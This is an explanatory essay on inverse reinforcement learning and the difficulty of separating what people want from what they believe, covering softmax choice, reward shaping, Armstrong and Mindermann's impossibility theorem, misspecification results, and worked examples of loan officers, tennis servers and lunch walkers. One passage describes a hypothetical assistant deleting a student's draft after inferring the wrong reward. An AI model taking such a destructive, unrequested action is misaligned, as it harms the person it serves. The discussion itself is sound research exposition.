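Economists who study *dynamic discrete choice* derived the same rule from different assumptions. They assume that people always pick the best action, but that they also respond to things the analyst can't see, such as a sore foot, so their choices look random to the analyst. If these hidden influences follow a certain statistical distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax. Much of the work in IRL instead assumes that the person gets some reward for behaving randomly. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would value behaving randomly, but the mathematics is nearly identical, so the two fields face the same difficulties.

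Standard IRL sets p to the true transition probabilities and searches for the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. The true probabilities are the wrong ones to use when the demonstrator is mistaken about them, because people choose according to the consequences they expect.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose we watch someone for so long that we know exactly how often they take each action in each state. The softmax rule then gives us

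log(probability of a / probability of a′) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Behaviour reveals only the differences between action values. It doesn't reveal how much of each difference comes from immediate rewards, later rewards, or what the person expects to happen.

Rawat and Rust count what is missing. With 10 states and 3 actions, the behaviour in each state gives us two independent numbers, since the three probabilities must add up to one. That makes 20 numbers in all. Against these they set 321 unknowns:

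| Unknown | How many |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | 1 |
| Rewards, after fixing one action's reward in each state | 20 |
| Believed transition probabilities (10 states × 3 actions × 10 next states) | 300 |

The count is slightly approximate. The transition probabilities for each state and action must add up to one, so only 270 are free, and there are 30 rewards if none are fixed in advance. The corrected total is 301 unknowns, which is hardly better, and nearly all of them are beliefs.

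Knowing the beliefs and the discount factor would still leave 30 rewards to work out from 20 numbers.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose 88% of the visitors who leave a railway station turn left, towards a café, and 12% turn right, towards a bakery. For simplicity, ignore discounting. The visitors may value the café 2 more than the bakery. They may also value turning left by 2 and not care where it leads. Or they may value the bakery 2 more than the café, but have an out-of-date guidebook that shows the two shops the wrong way round. All three explanations fit the behaviour perfectly, but they give different predictions when something changes:

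| What explains the 88% | Share turning left with an accurate map | Share turning left if the shops swap places and visitors know | Share turning left if the bakery offers a voucher worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They prefer the café | 88% | 12% | 73% |
| They like turning left | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| They prefer the bakery but have the wrong guidebook | 12% | 88% | 95% |

The first two explanations are related by *reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Take any reward function, give each state an arbitrary number h, and change the rewards to

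r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

This gives people a bonus for moving towards a state with a high h and takes it back when they act there, so their behaviour doesn't change. If h is 2 for the café and 0 elsewhere, the reward for visiting the café moves to turning left. Since h can be any number in each of 10 states, it accounts for the 10 missing numbers in the earlier example. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards consistent with a softmax demonstrator's behaviour have exactly one free number per state.

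We can always fit the observed choices by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often people take it. This gives −0.13 for turning left and −2.13 for turning right, which differ by 2, so the softmax rule returns the original 88% and 12%. Rawat and Rust call this estimator trivial. Computing it requires no knowledge of where either street leads, and it contains the same information as an imitator. A new system trained on this reward would reproduce the visitors' habits, but we still wouldn't know whether they wanted coffee.

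A shaped reward cancels out only under the transition probabilities used to construct it, so it can fail when the environment changes. After the shops swap places, for example, a reward for turning left sends people to the bakery. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a more general result of this kind and concludes that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will work in another.

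Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots from demonstrations and then disabled two of their legs. A robot trained by a method that mixes the reward with the original body's movements failed completely, but one trained by a method designed to separate the two developed a new way of crawling. Fu and colleagues prove that this separation works when actions have predictable results and the reward depends only on the state, not on the action, but economists can rarely assume either condition.

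Some predictions are reliable even when the reward is uncertain. In the table, the voucher has the same effect on visitors who prefer the café and visitors who like turning left, because it adds a known amount to the value of turning right. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that several kinds of prediction have this property. But the voucher has the opposite effect on visitors with the wrong guidebook, so a prediction that doesn't depend on which reward we choose can still depend on what people believe.

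### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

One response is to infer the demonstrator's beliefs along with their values, rather than assume that the demonstrator is well informed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for imaginary people walking around a small map to find lunch. The model allows for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open, and for plans that people later abandon.

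To model the abandoned plans, they used *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. A larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and one-day steps, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, but then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

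A *naive* person doesn't foresee such changes of mind. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café along the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she gets close to the shop, she gives in and eats there. A *sophisticated* person, Beth, has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the café.

Alice's route is hard to explain with a standard IRL method. If she wanted doughnuts, an identical shop was nearer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. The method would have to attribute her route to chance.

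Evans and colleagues instead considered many possible people. Each had a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones were open, a level of impatience, a level of randomness, and a type (naive, sophisticated or consistent). For each of these people, a program calculated how likely they would be to take the observed route, and then applied Bayes' rule:

P(person | route) is proportional to P(route | person) × P(person)

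The program assigns a probability to every combination of beliefs and preferences instead of giving one best guess. The inference for Alice was that either her behaviour was very random or she was naive. If she was naive, she must have preferred the café to the doughnuts, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnut shop.

Beth's route shows how beliefs and preferences depend on each other. Suppose her route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Her route is good evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. The program rightly keeps both possibilities, because the route alone can't show which is true.

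Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed and that he usually preferred the café rated temptation as the best explanation. In another, 71 people explained a route in their own words without knowing what the walker believed. Most of their explanations matched something in the model, such as "he did not know there was a closer location". For each route, the three explanations that people found most plausible were also the model's top three, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

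In the last experiment, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A model that did not account for temptation would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. When 50 people judged the same behavior, 54% also said the walker preferred the café.

That last result is weak evidence, since 27 people out of 50 is close to an even split. The written explanations are more convincing, and suggest that people routinely consider what someone believed when judging what they wanted. But the walker was imaginary, so agreement with human observers can't show that a model inferred the walker's lunch preferences correctly. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human guesses.

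The method's results also depend on which possible people it includes and the probability it assigns to each in advance. It gave equal probability to every value within a chosen range. With so few observations, different starting assumptions could lead to different conclusions about Beth and the noodles.

### Learning the mistake first

Another approach is to study the person's beliefs separately, in situations where we already know what they want. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, applied this to people operating machines. A novice pilot who keeps crashing probably doesn't want to crash, but may be flying sensibly according to a wrong idea of how the craft responds.

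Their method has two stages. In the first, users carry out tasks with a known goal, such as landing at a marked spot. The researchers fix the reward and look for beliefs about the transition probabilities that would make the users' actions sensible under the softmax rule. In the second, users pursue unknown goals, and the researchers fix the estimated beliefs and infer the reward.

The first stage needs several tasks. If a user has only ever tried to reach one spot, we could explain any behaviour by supposing the user thinks every action leads there. That belief wouldn't explain the same user's attempts to reach a different spot. It also helps to assume that users' expectations aren't too far from reality, for example that they expect each button to do something some button really does.

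Reddy and colleagues gave a simulated user in a grid world badly wrong beliefs about its dynamics. Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew the true dynamics, did poorly at inferring what the user wanted, while the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. The researchers see this as consistent with a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann about people whose rewards and rationality are both unknown.

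They also had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The estimated beliefs were consistent with this, since the players' actions would have been closer to ideal in a slower game with weaker forces.

The researchers then used these beliefs to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the software calculated where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thrusters would take it there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the statement "My intended actions were carried out" 2.75 on average without help and 5.25 with it.

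This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players held them. A player who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly would also do better in a slower game, and the assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may also know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because the true one is too hard to plan with. The distinction may not matter much for assisting a pilot, but it would matter if we wanted to correct the pilot's beliefs, because explaining gravity wouldn't help a player who already understands it but reacts slowly.

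*Inverse rational control*, a method from neuroscience, estimates rewards and beliefs together. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an animal is "rational but not optimal", meaning that it makes the best choices it can given a flawed picture of the world. The animal also gets only noisy information from its senses, and the experimenter can't see that information.

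The researchers first train a neural network to act well in a family of tasks with different rewards, dynamics and sensory noise. The network receives these settings as input, so they can make it behave like an animal with any combination of them. They then search for the settings that best explain an animal's observed actions, averaging over what the animal might have sensed.

This method reduces the number of unknowns by describing rewards and beliefs with a few adjustable settings, rather than a separate number for every state and action. In a simulated task about catching fireflies, it recovered the true settings of artificial agents drawn from the family of tasks that it searches. A real animal might not fit any task in that family, and the method would still return the closest match, whether or not the animal held the beliefs that match describes.

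### Assumptions that pin down the reward

Economists most often assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. An analyst can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happened. In the example with 10 states and 3 actions, this removes up to 300 unknowns. But the assumption is wrong for the visitors with the wrong guidebook, and an analyst who assumes these visitors know where the shops are will wrongly conclude that they like the café.

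Some methods make a similar assumption implicitly. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction online and decide after each episode whether to continue. It isn't clear how to model what readers expect from the next episode, so the method uses the episodes that followed. This assumes that readers' expectations were right on average. If a series kept disappointing readers who expected it to improve, the method could overestimate how much they enjoyed it.

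Assuming rational expectations still leaves one free number per state, so the analyst also needs a known reward in each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the usual solution, which is to fix the reward of one reference action in every state, for example by setting the reward for an outside option to zero. In the fiction study, the reference action was to stop reading. With 10 states, fixing its reward reduces the 30 unknown rewards to 20, which matches the 20 numbers that behaviour provides. The 2025 paper also develops ways to measure the statistical uncertainty when flexible machine-learning models estimate the other rewards.

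Those error margins don't cover errors in the reference reward itself. Rawat and Rust call the assumption about this reward "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give bad predictions. Visitors to the station who turn left and those who turn right may both enjoy the walk, but we couldn't tell how much from their turns, however many we observed.

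Observing people in more than one environment lets us infer their rewards with less guesswork. Cao and colleagues proved that if two softmax demonstrators have the same reward function but face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their behaviour identifies the rewards up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any decision. Differences in the demonstrators' discount factors can also identify the rewards in this way.

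Roughly counted, two environments with 10 states and three actions leave 20 unknown numbers, one per state in each environment. The same reward function has to explain the behaviour in both, which gives 30 equations, one for each combination of state and action. If the environments are too alike, many of these equations repeat each other, and small errors in measuring behaviour can become large errors in the rewards.

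Researchers may not need many environments if they can choose them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a method for an observer who can place the demonstrator in any environment. The number of environments the method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so going from 100 states to 10,000 adds relatively few. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a single demonstrator is enough if the environment changes over time and the demonstrator adapts.

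False beliefs can violate that last condition. Suppose the café and the bakery swap places, but visitors who like the café don't hear about it and keep turning left. An analyst who assumes they know about the swap will see them turn left in two quite different environments and confidently conclude that they like turning left. Experimenters could reduce this risk by giving demonstrators time to learn each new environment, or by asking them where they think each street leads.

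### When the reward is known

If we know what someone wants, we can infer what they believe. Suppose a researcher will charge each of the two people with umbrellas an extra 5 for getting wet. The one who expects rain with 20% probability will now accept up to 20% × 15 = 3 worth of bother to avoid it, and the one who expects rain with 40% probability will accept up to 40% × 10 = 4. Both would accept up to 2 before the charge, so dividing each increase by 5 gives that person's believed chance of rain. We can then divide the original 2 by that chance to find how much each person minded getting wet before the charge.

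Adding a known reward to an unknown one was enough here because there was only one belief to find. In a problem with many states, an analyst who knew every reward would still have to infer hundreds of believed probabilities from only a few observed numbers. The analyst therefore also has to assume that the beliefs follow some simple pattern.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies professional tennis because the goal is unusually clear. A server wants to win the game, and chooses whether to serve to the receiver's left, right or body. The study covers ten pairings of elite men, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, using point-by-point records from an online match-charting project. It uses 32 parameters to describe the chance that each serve lands in and the chance that the server then wins the rally. These chances could depend on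 the score and the directions of recent serves.

Anderson and colleagues first estimated these chances from how points actually turned out, then calculated the best serve in every situation. All ten servers could have done better. The calculated strategy would raise the share of service games Nadal wins against Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, and the share Djokovic wins against Nadal from 83% to about 94%. These gains assume that the receiver doesn't react. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy to players, because opponents would eventually notice the pattern.

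They then looked for chances that would make the players' actual serves sensible, and interpreted these as the servers' beliefs. To do so, they had to assume how far ahead a server plans. They tried three versions, in which the server tries to succeed with the current serve, to win the current point, or to win the whole game. The beliefs they inferred imply quite different rates of winning service games:

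| Server and receiver | Service games actually won | Implied if the server plans for this serve | Implied if the server plans for this point | Implied if the server plans for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 72% | 58% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 85% | 72% |

Assuming the same goal, Nadal's serves suggest that he was far too pessimistic about his chances against Federer if he was planning for the whole game, but about right overall if he was planning one point at a time. In the second case, he could still have been wrong about individual serves.

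Shorter planning usually explained the data best. By the researchers' measure of fit, planning for the point was the best explanation in four of the ten pairings, planning for the serve in three, and planning for the whole game in only one. In the other two, a flexible description of the serves that made no assumption about the goal did better than all three.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the servers' main problem was wrong beliefs rather than poor planning. Their best argument is that with accurate beliefs, planning one point at a time would win nearly as many games as planning the whole game, so looking only one point ahead can't explain most of the lost games. For Nadal against Djokovic, the two approaches would do equally well.

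The exact beliefs are less certain. Good players vary their serves so that opponents can't predict them, but in these models a server has little reason to vary unless the directions seem about equally good. The method therefore tends to infer that servers believe the directions are about equally good. A server who knows that one direction works better, but sometimes serves elsewhere to be unpredictable, could appear in the estimates as one who doesn't know which serve is best.

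## When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown too: Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Methods for inferring false beliefs still assume that people act sensibly on their beliefs, or fail to in a few known ways, such as giving in to temptation. Real people fall short of their aims in many other ways, and nobody has a complete list. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that from behaviour alone, no algorithm can work out both what a person wants and how good they are at getting it, however much it observes.

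### Many planners, one policy

A *policy*, written π, is a full description of what someone does in every situation. A *planner*, p, is the process that turns the person's reward function R into that policy, including any false beliefs, biases and lapses:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy π and of how the environment works, so a lack of data can't be the problem. The observer only has to split π into a reward function and a planner, which maps rewards to policies. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A planner that outputs π whatever the reward is fits every reward function, so the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't rule out any of them.

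Suppose officer 2 can approve or refuse a B applicant with a score of 75%. Approving would earn the lender 300 × 0.75 − 700 × 0.25 = 50 on average, and refusing would earn nothing. Officer 2 wants the lender to make money but puts the chance of repayment at 65%, so he or she expects approval to lose 50 and refuses. The table compares this explanation for the refusal with officer 1's dislike of group B and with three stranger explanations.

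| Explanation | Reward for approving | Reward for refusing | How the planner chooses | Best action according to this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 2's mistake | 50 | 0 | Highest expected reward, but misjudges approving as −50 | Approve |
| Officer 1's dislike | −50 | 0 | Highest expected reward | Refuse |
| Perfect maximiser | 0 | 1 | Highest reward | Refuse |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the reward | Either |
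| Perfect minimiser | 0 | −1 | Lowest reward | Approve |

All five explanations predict a refusal. The perfect maximiser wants to do what the officer did. The indifferent planner has no aims and refuses anyway. The perfect minimiser hates refusing applicants and always chooses the option it hates most. These three explanations also work for every other file the officer handled. For the maximiser, for example, we can give a reward of 1 to whatever the officer did with each file and 0 to the alternative.

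In science, this kind of ambiguity is often harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. But an assistant has to act on the preferences it infers, and the last column of the table shows that its actions would depend on which explanation it accepted. For example, if it accepted that the officer was a perfect minimiser, it would do the opposite of everything the officer had ever done.

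Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how large an assistant's *regret* could be. Regret is the difference between the reward the assistant earns and the most it could have earned. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant with no information about the reward can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and it can't guarantee less.

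### Why simplicity doesn't help

The three strange explanations look contrived, so one might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

If a planner and reward explain a person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward generates that behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The strange pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they need only a program for the policy plus a few extra lines, such as "the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does, and the planner picks the highest reward".

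A sensible explanation seems to need more, because it has to specify how far each bias makes the person fall short of their aims in each situation. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include such differences. In the simpler case of the loan officers, "Approve A from 70% and B from 80%" is shorter than an explanation that also mentions profits, losses and a ten-point mistake.

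The argument depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as picking the highest reward have short programs, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange pairs are among the simplest, but only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex. Their evidence is that biases are complicated, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple formula for inferring someone's aims from their actions, despite thousands of years of thought. This is suggestive, but the conjecture could be wrong. If the shortest way to describe everything a person does is to state their aims and biases, then the sensible pair is the shortest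 program for the policy, and the strange pairs are slightly longer.

Even then, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose officer 2 wanted the lender to lose money, still believed that the applicant had a 65% chance of repaying, and always chose the option that seemed *worst* for this aim. Approving would seem worth 50 and refusing 0, so the officer would refuse. This explanation is barely longer than the original, since it only swaps "highest" for "lowest" and gains for losses.

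Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Choosing the simplest reward favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is always zero, while choosing the simplest planner favours the perfect maximiser and minimiser. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not similar explanations that divide the complexity between planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the problem remains if the measure includes a program's running time, given a suitable way of passing the reward to the planner.

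### Why more environments don't help

An analyst who watches softmax demonstrators in sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards, but only because the analyst knows how the planner will respond to each environment. An unknown planner might respond in any way, so each new observation only adds to the policy that a planner and reward must together produce.

For example, when the lender starts taking collateral, officer 2's cut-off for B moves to 60% and officer 1's to about 67%. We can tell the two officers apart by these cut-offs if we assume that both maximise their reward. But the cut-off would also move to 60% for the reversed version of officer 2, who wants losses and always picks the worst option.

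Assuming that people plan in the same way in every environment still isn't enough to determine what they value, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Someone who maximises a reward in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative in every task.

### Assumptions about when people err

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Here, observation alone can't supply the extra assumptions needed about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*.

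The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether this matters in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suggest that the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. Armstrong, who describes the objection in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, agrees. But we conclude this from our knowledge of champions and high stakes, not from the moves alone, whereas a parent who loses to a small child may well have been trying to lose.

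Russell's objection seems right about the perfect minimiser. Almost everybody would accept that people usually try to get what they want, and this is enough to rule out reversed rewards. But this assumption doesn't tell us whether a loan officer has a dislike or a false belief, because an officer with either one is trying to get what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker example. A woman holds a full house, and her opponent, Bob, could beat it with only one possible hand. He is unlikely to have that hand, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two aims are opposites.

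We could find out by examining how she decides, and whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if we can tell what the signals in her brain stand for. It would be more practical to watch her play when she knows what Bob is holding.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to recognise manipulation. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advert, they may want it, or the advert may have got them to act against their own aims. A system that assumed people were always rational would conclude that they wanted the product.

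### Whether people's shared judgements can fill the gap

People constantly judge what others want and when others are mistaken, and they often agree. The volunteers who explained walkers' lunch routes for Evans and colleagues are one example. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Developers could try to find these assumptions and build them into a model.

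However, people sometimes disagree about why someone acted as they did and what would have been rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation of someone's behaviour therefore depends partly on the explainer's culture and views.

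Armstrong's post suggests getting the assumptions from large language models. These models are trained on vast amounts of text, much of it about what people wanted and why they failed to get it. We could probably learn from a language model that chess champions try to win. It is less clear that we could learn whether a particular loan officer was prejudiced or misinformed, since people writing about such cases disagree and may share the officer's false belief.

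*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write computer programs that describe observed behaviour. The method makes fewer assumptions than IRL about the people it models, so it can represent everyday habits that don't maximise any reward. This should help predict what people do, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Two programs might both reproduce officer 2's refusals, one using a variable called "estimated risk" and the other using one called "dislike". As in the poker example, we would need to know whether the names match anything in the officer's head.

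*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which teaches robots from a few demonstrations, also represents a demonstrator's intentions as programs. It evaluates each candidate program using a model of a planner with limited rationality. The intentions can take many forms, but the researchers still have to choose the planner.

Another option is to accept that several explanations fit and work out what each one predicts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does this to work out which actions an AI system might take in a new situation when we only partly know its picture of the world. For the loan officers, if we allow any mixture of dislike and false belief that fits the old decisions, the B cut-off after the lender starts taking collateral should be between 60% and about 67%. That range could be narrow enough for a lender forecasting loan volumes, though it doesn't settle whether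 the officers are prejudiced.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn a person's biases instead of having researchers specify them. One of their examples is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. If we assume the student is rational apart from random errors, we can't tell whether they underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If we wrongly assume the student cares too much about short-term rewards, we might conclude they enjoy writing through the night. An assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

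The experiments used simulated demonstrators moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some demonstrators were optimal, while others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a version that acted partly at random. A neural network learned to imitate how these demonstrators planned. The researchers then looked for the rewards that made the network best reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour.

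They tried two ways of getting round the theorem. In one, the algorithm first saw 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards, learned the planner from them, and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, it knew none of the demonstrators' rewards but started with a planner trained to be optimal, and then adjusted the planner and rewards together. The table shows how much of the possible reward a new system could earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all the demonstrators:

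| Method | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|
| Network assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Network assumes a softmax demonstrator | 80% |
| Network learns the planner from known rewards | 90% |
| Network learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Network learns planner and rewards together, without that start | 3% |
| Exact calculation assumes a near-optimal demonstrator | 72% |

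Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. We would expect the 3% result from the theorem, because the algorithm can't tell good squares from bad ones without some assumption that demonstrators are competent.

Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because the network was an imperfect planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, exact calculation earned 98% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy lost more reward than learning the biases gained. That seems too pessimistic, because exact calculation averaged only 72% over all the demonstrators. It did well with the optimal and impatient demonstrators that didn't act at random, so it must have done much worse with some of the others.

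A more serious limitation is that the demonstrators were artificial and had the same biases in every task. A real person may be overconfident about deadlines but too cautious about money.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and also worked on simulated robot-arm tasks, even when the demonstrations were poor. This suggests that the weak results in 2019 were partly due to the neural-network planner.

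The method needs the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, and somebody has to supply the true rewards for the training examples. It also can't distinguish between people who behave identically. Suppose half of the officers in the training data who use an 80% cut-off for B are like officer 1 and half are like officer 2. The reward for approving the applicant with a score of 75% is −50 for the first kind and 50 for the second. A network trained to minimise its squared error would predict the average, 0, which is wrong for both kinds of officer.

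### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In most applications, researchers assume a planner and hope it is close enough. In a blog post on IRL, Steinhardt and Evans described how this can go wrong if researchers misunderstand what a person can do, what they know, or what they are planning. For example, someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong bottle, or may want the side effects.

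They also simulated a procrastinator who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. Under a model that assumed rational choices with some random noise, the probability that this person didn't care about the task was very high after six days. When the person finally did it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and the estimate returned to roughly its original value. Under a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the probability that the person didn't care never became high.

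Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a model has the right reward. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal but makes a few small errors about how the person pursues it could easily predict less accurately.

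Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are safe. If an analyst assumes that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, no error is safe. An analyst who makes the softmax assumption can still identify the best behaviour for the demonstrator's aims if the demonstrator chooses the best action more often than any other in every situation. But if the analyst also wants to correctly rank all the other ways of behaving, the only safe error is about how random the demonstrator is.

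This doesn't help with officer 2, who always refuses B applicants with a score of 75%, even though approving them would serve the officer's aims. The softmax guarantee covers only people who make occasional slips, and this officer makes the same mistake consistently.

Standard models can also infer the wrong reward if the analyst is wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors in these would lead to similar rewards, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proved that they might not. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be at least as far from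 the true one as an unrelated reward would be, which is about 0.5. For the softmax model, even a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce a reward that is almost the opposite of the true one.

For example, suppose a person can take a trip that they value at 2 for the enjoyment, and that also requires them to pay 900 now and returns 1,000 one step later. Their discount factor is 0.90, so the payments cancel out (0.90 × 1,000 − 900 = 0). Only the enjoyment affects their choice, and a softmax demonstrator will take the trip 88% of the time. An analyst who knows the payments but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will calculate that they have a net value of 10. To explain the same 88%, the analyst must conclude that the person dislikes the trip by 8. If the payments were 9 and 10 instead, the same error would reduce the inferred enjoyment only from 2 to 1.9.

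Small errors therefore matter most when the known stakes are large compared with the preference we want to measure. The loan officers' stakes are large in this sense, since each percentage point of error about an officer's beliefs changes the expected value of a loan, and so the inferred dislike, by 10.

Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, where a single bad example breaks a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid some of the problems. Their later synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also mentions experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them. So improving the planner is still worthwhile, even though a nearly correct model may not give a nearly correct reward.

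### Stating the objective

Economists often avoid this problem by stating the objective in advance, as Kleinberg and colleagues did for bail judges and Anderson and colleagues did for tennis players. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the economists fix the reward, or most of it, and attribute any behavior that doesn't fit it to the planner.

This is also a normative assumption, but it has the advantage of being explicit. A law or an employer's instructions can specify what the decision-maker is supposed to aim for, and critics can argue about whether that is the right aim. A stated objective may be all we need to judge whether someone is doing their job.

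It is less useful for learning what the person wants. If we assume that officer 1 cares only about the lender's profit, we will misread that officer's dislike of group B as a ten-point mistake about repayment. This is the reverse of misreading officer 2's mistake as a dislike. An isodiscrimination curve includes both interpretations, but drawing one still requires assuming that the decision-maker tries to maximise something.

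*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions that assumption as well. It criticises AI researchers for taking from economics the idea that people approximately maximise expected utility. It argues that some values cannot be compared on a single scale and that people partly construct their preferences as they go. If so, some decisions may have no fixed reward function for an algorithm to find.

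Asking officers what they believe, as Bohren and colleagues asked employers, rules out some explanations without assuming what the officers want. But we must still assume that they act on the beliefs they report. An officer might sincerely say that 70% of B applicants with a score of 80% repay, never think about that figure when reading a file, and refuse people out of dislike. Assuming that people act on their beliefs is much weaker than assuming that they are perfectly rational, and experimenters can partly test it by correcting a belief and seeing whether the decisions change.

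## Raters who label posts and compare AI answers

Developers often pay people to label posts or compare chatbot answers. Unlike analysts working from old court or loan files, developers can choose what to ask, and the choice affects the answers they get.

### Describing a post or judging it

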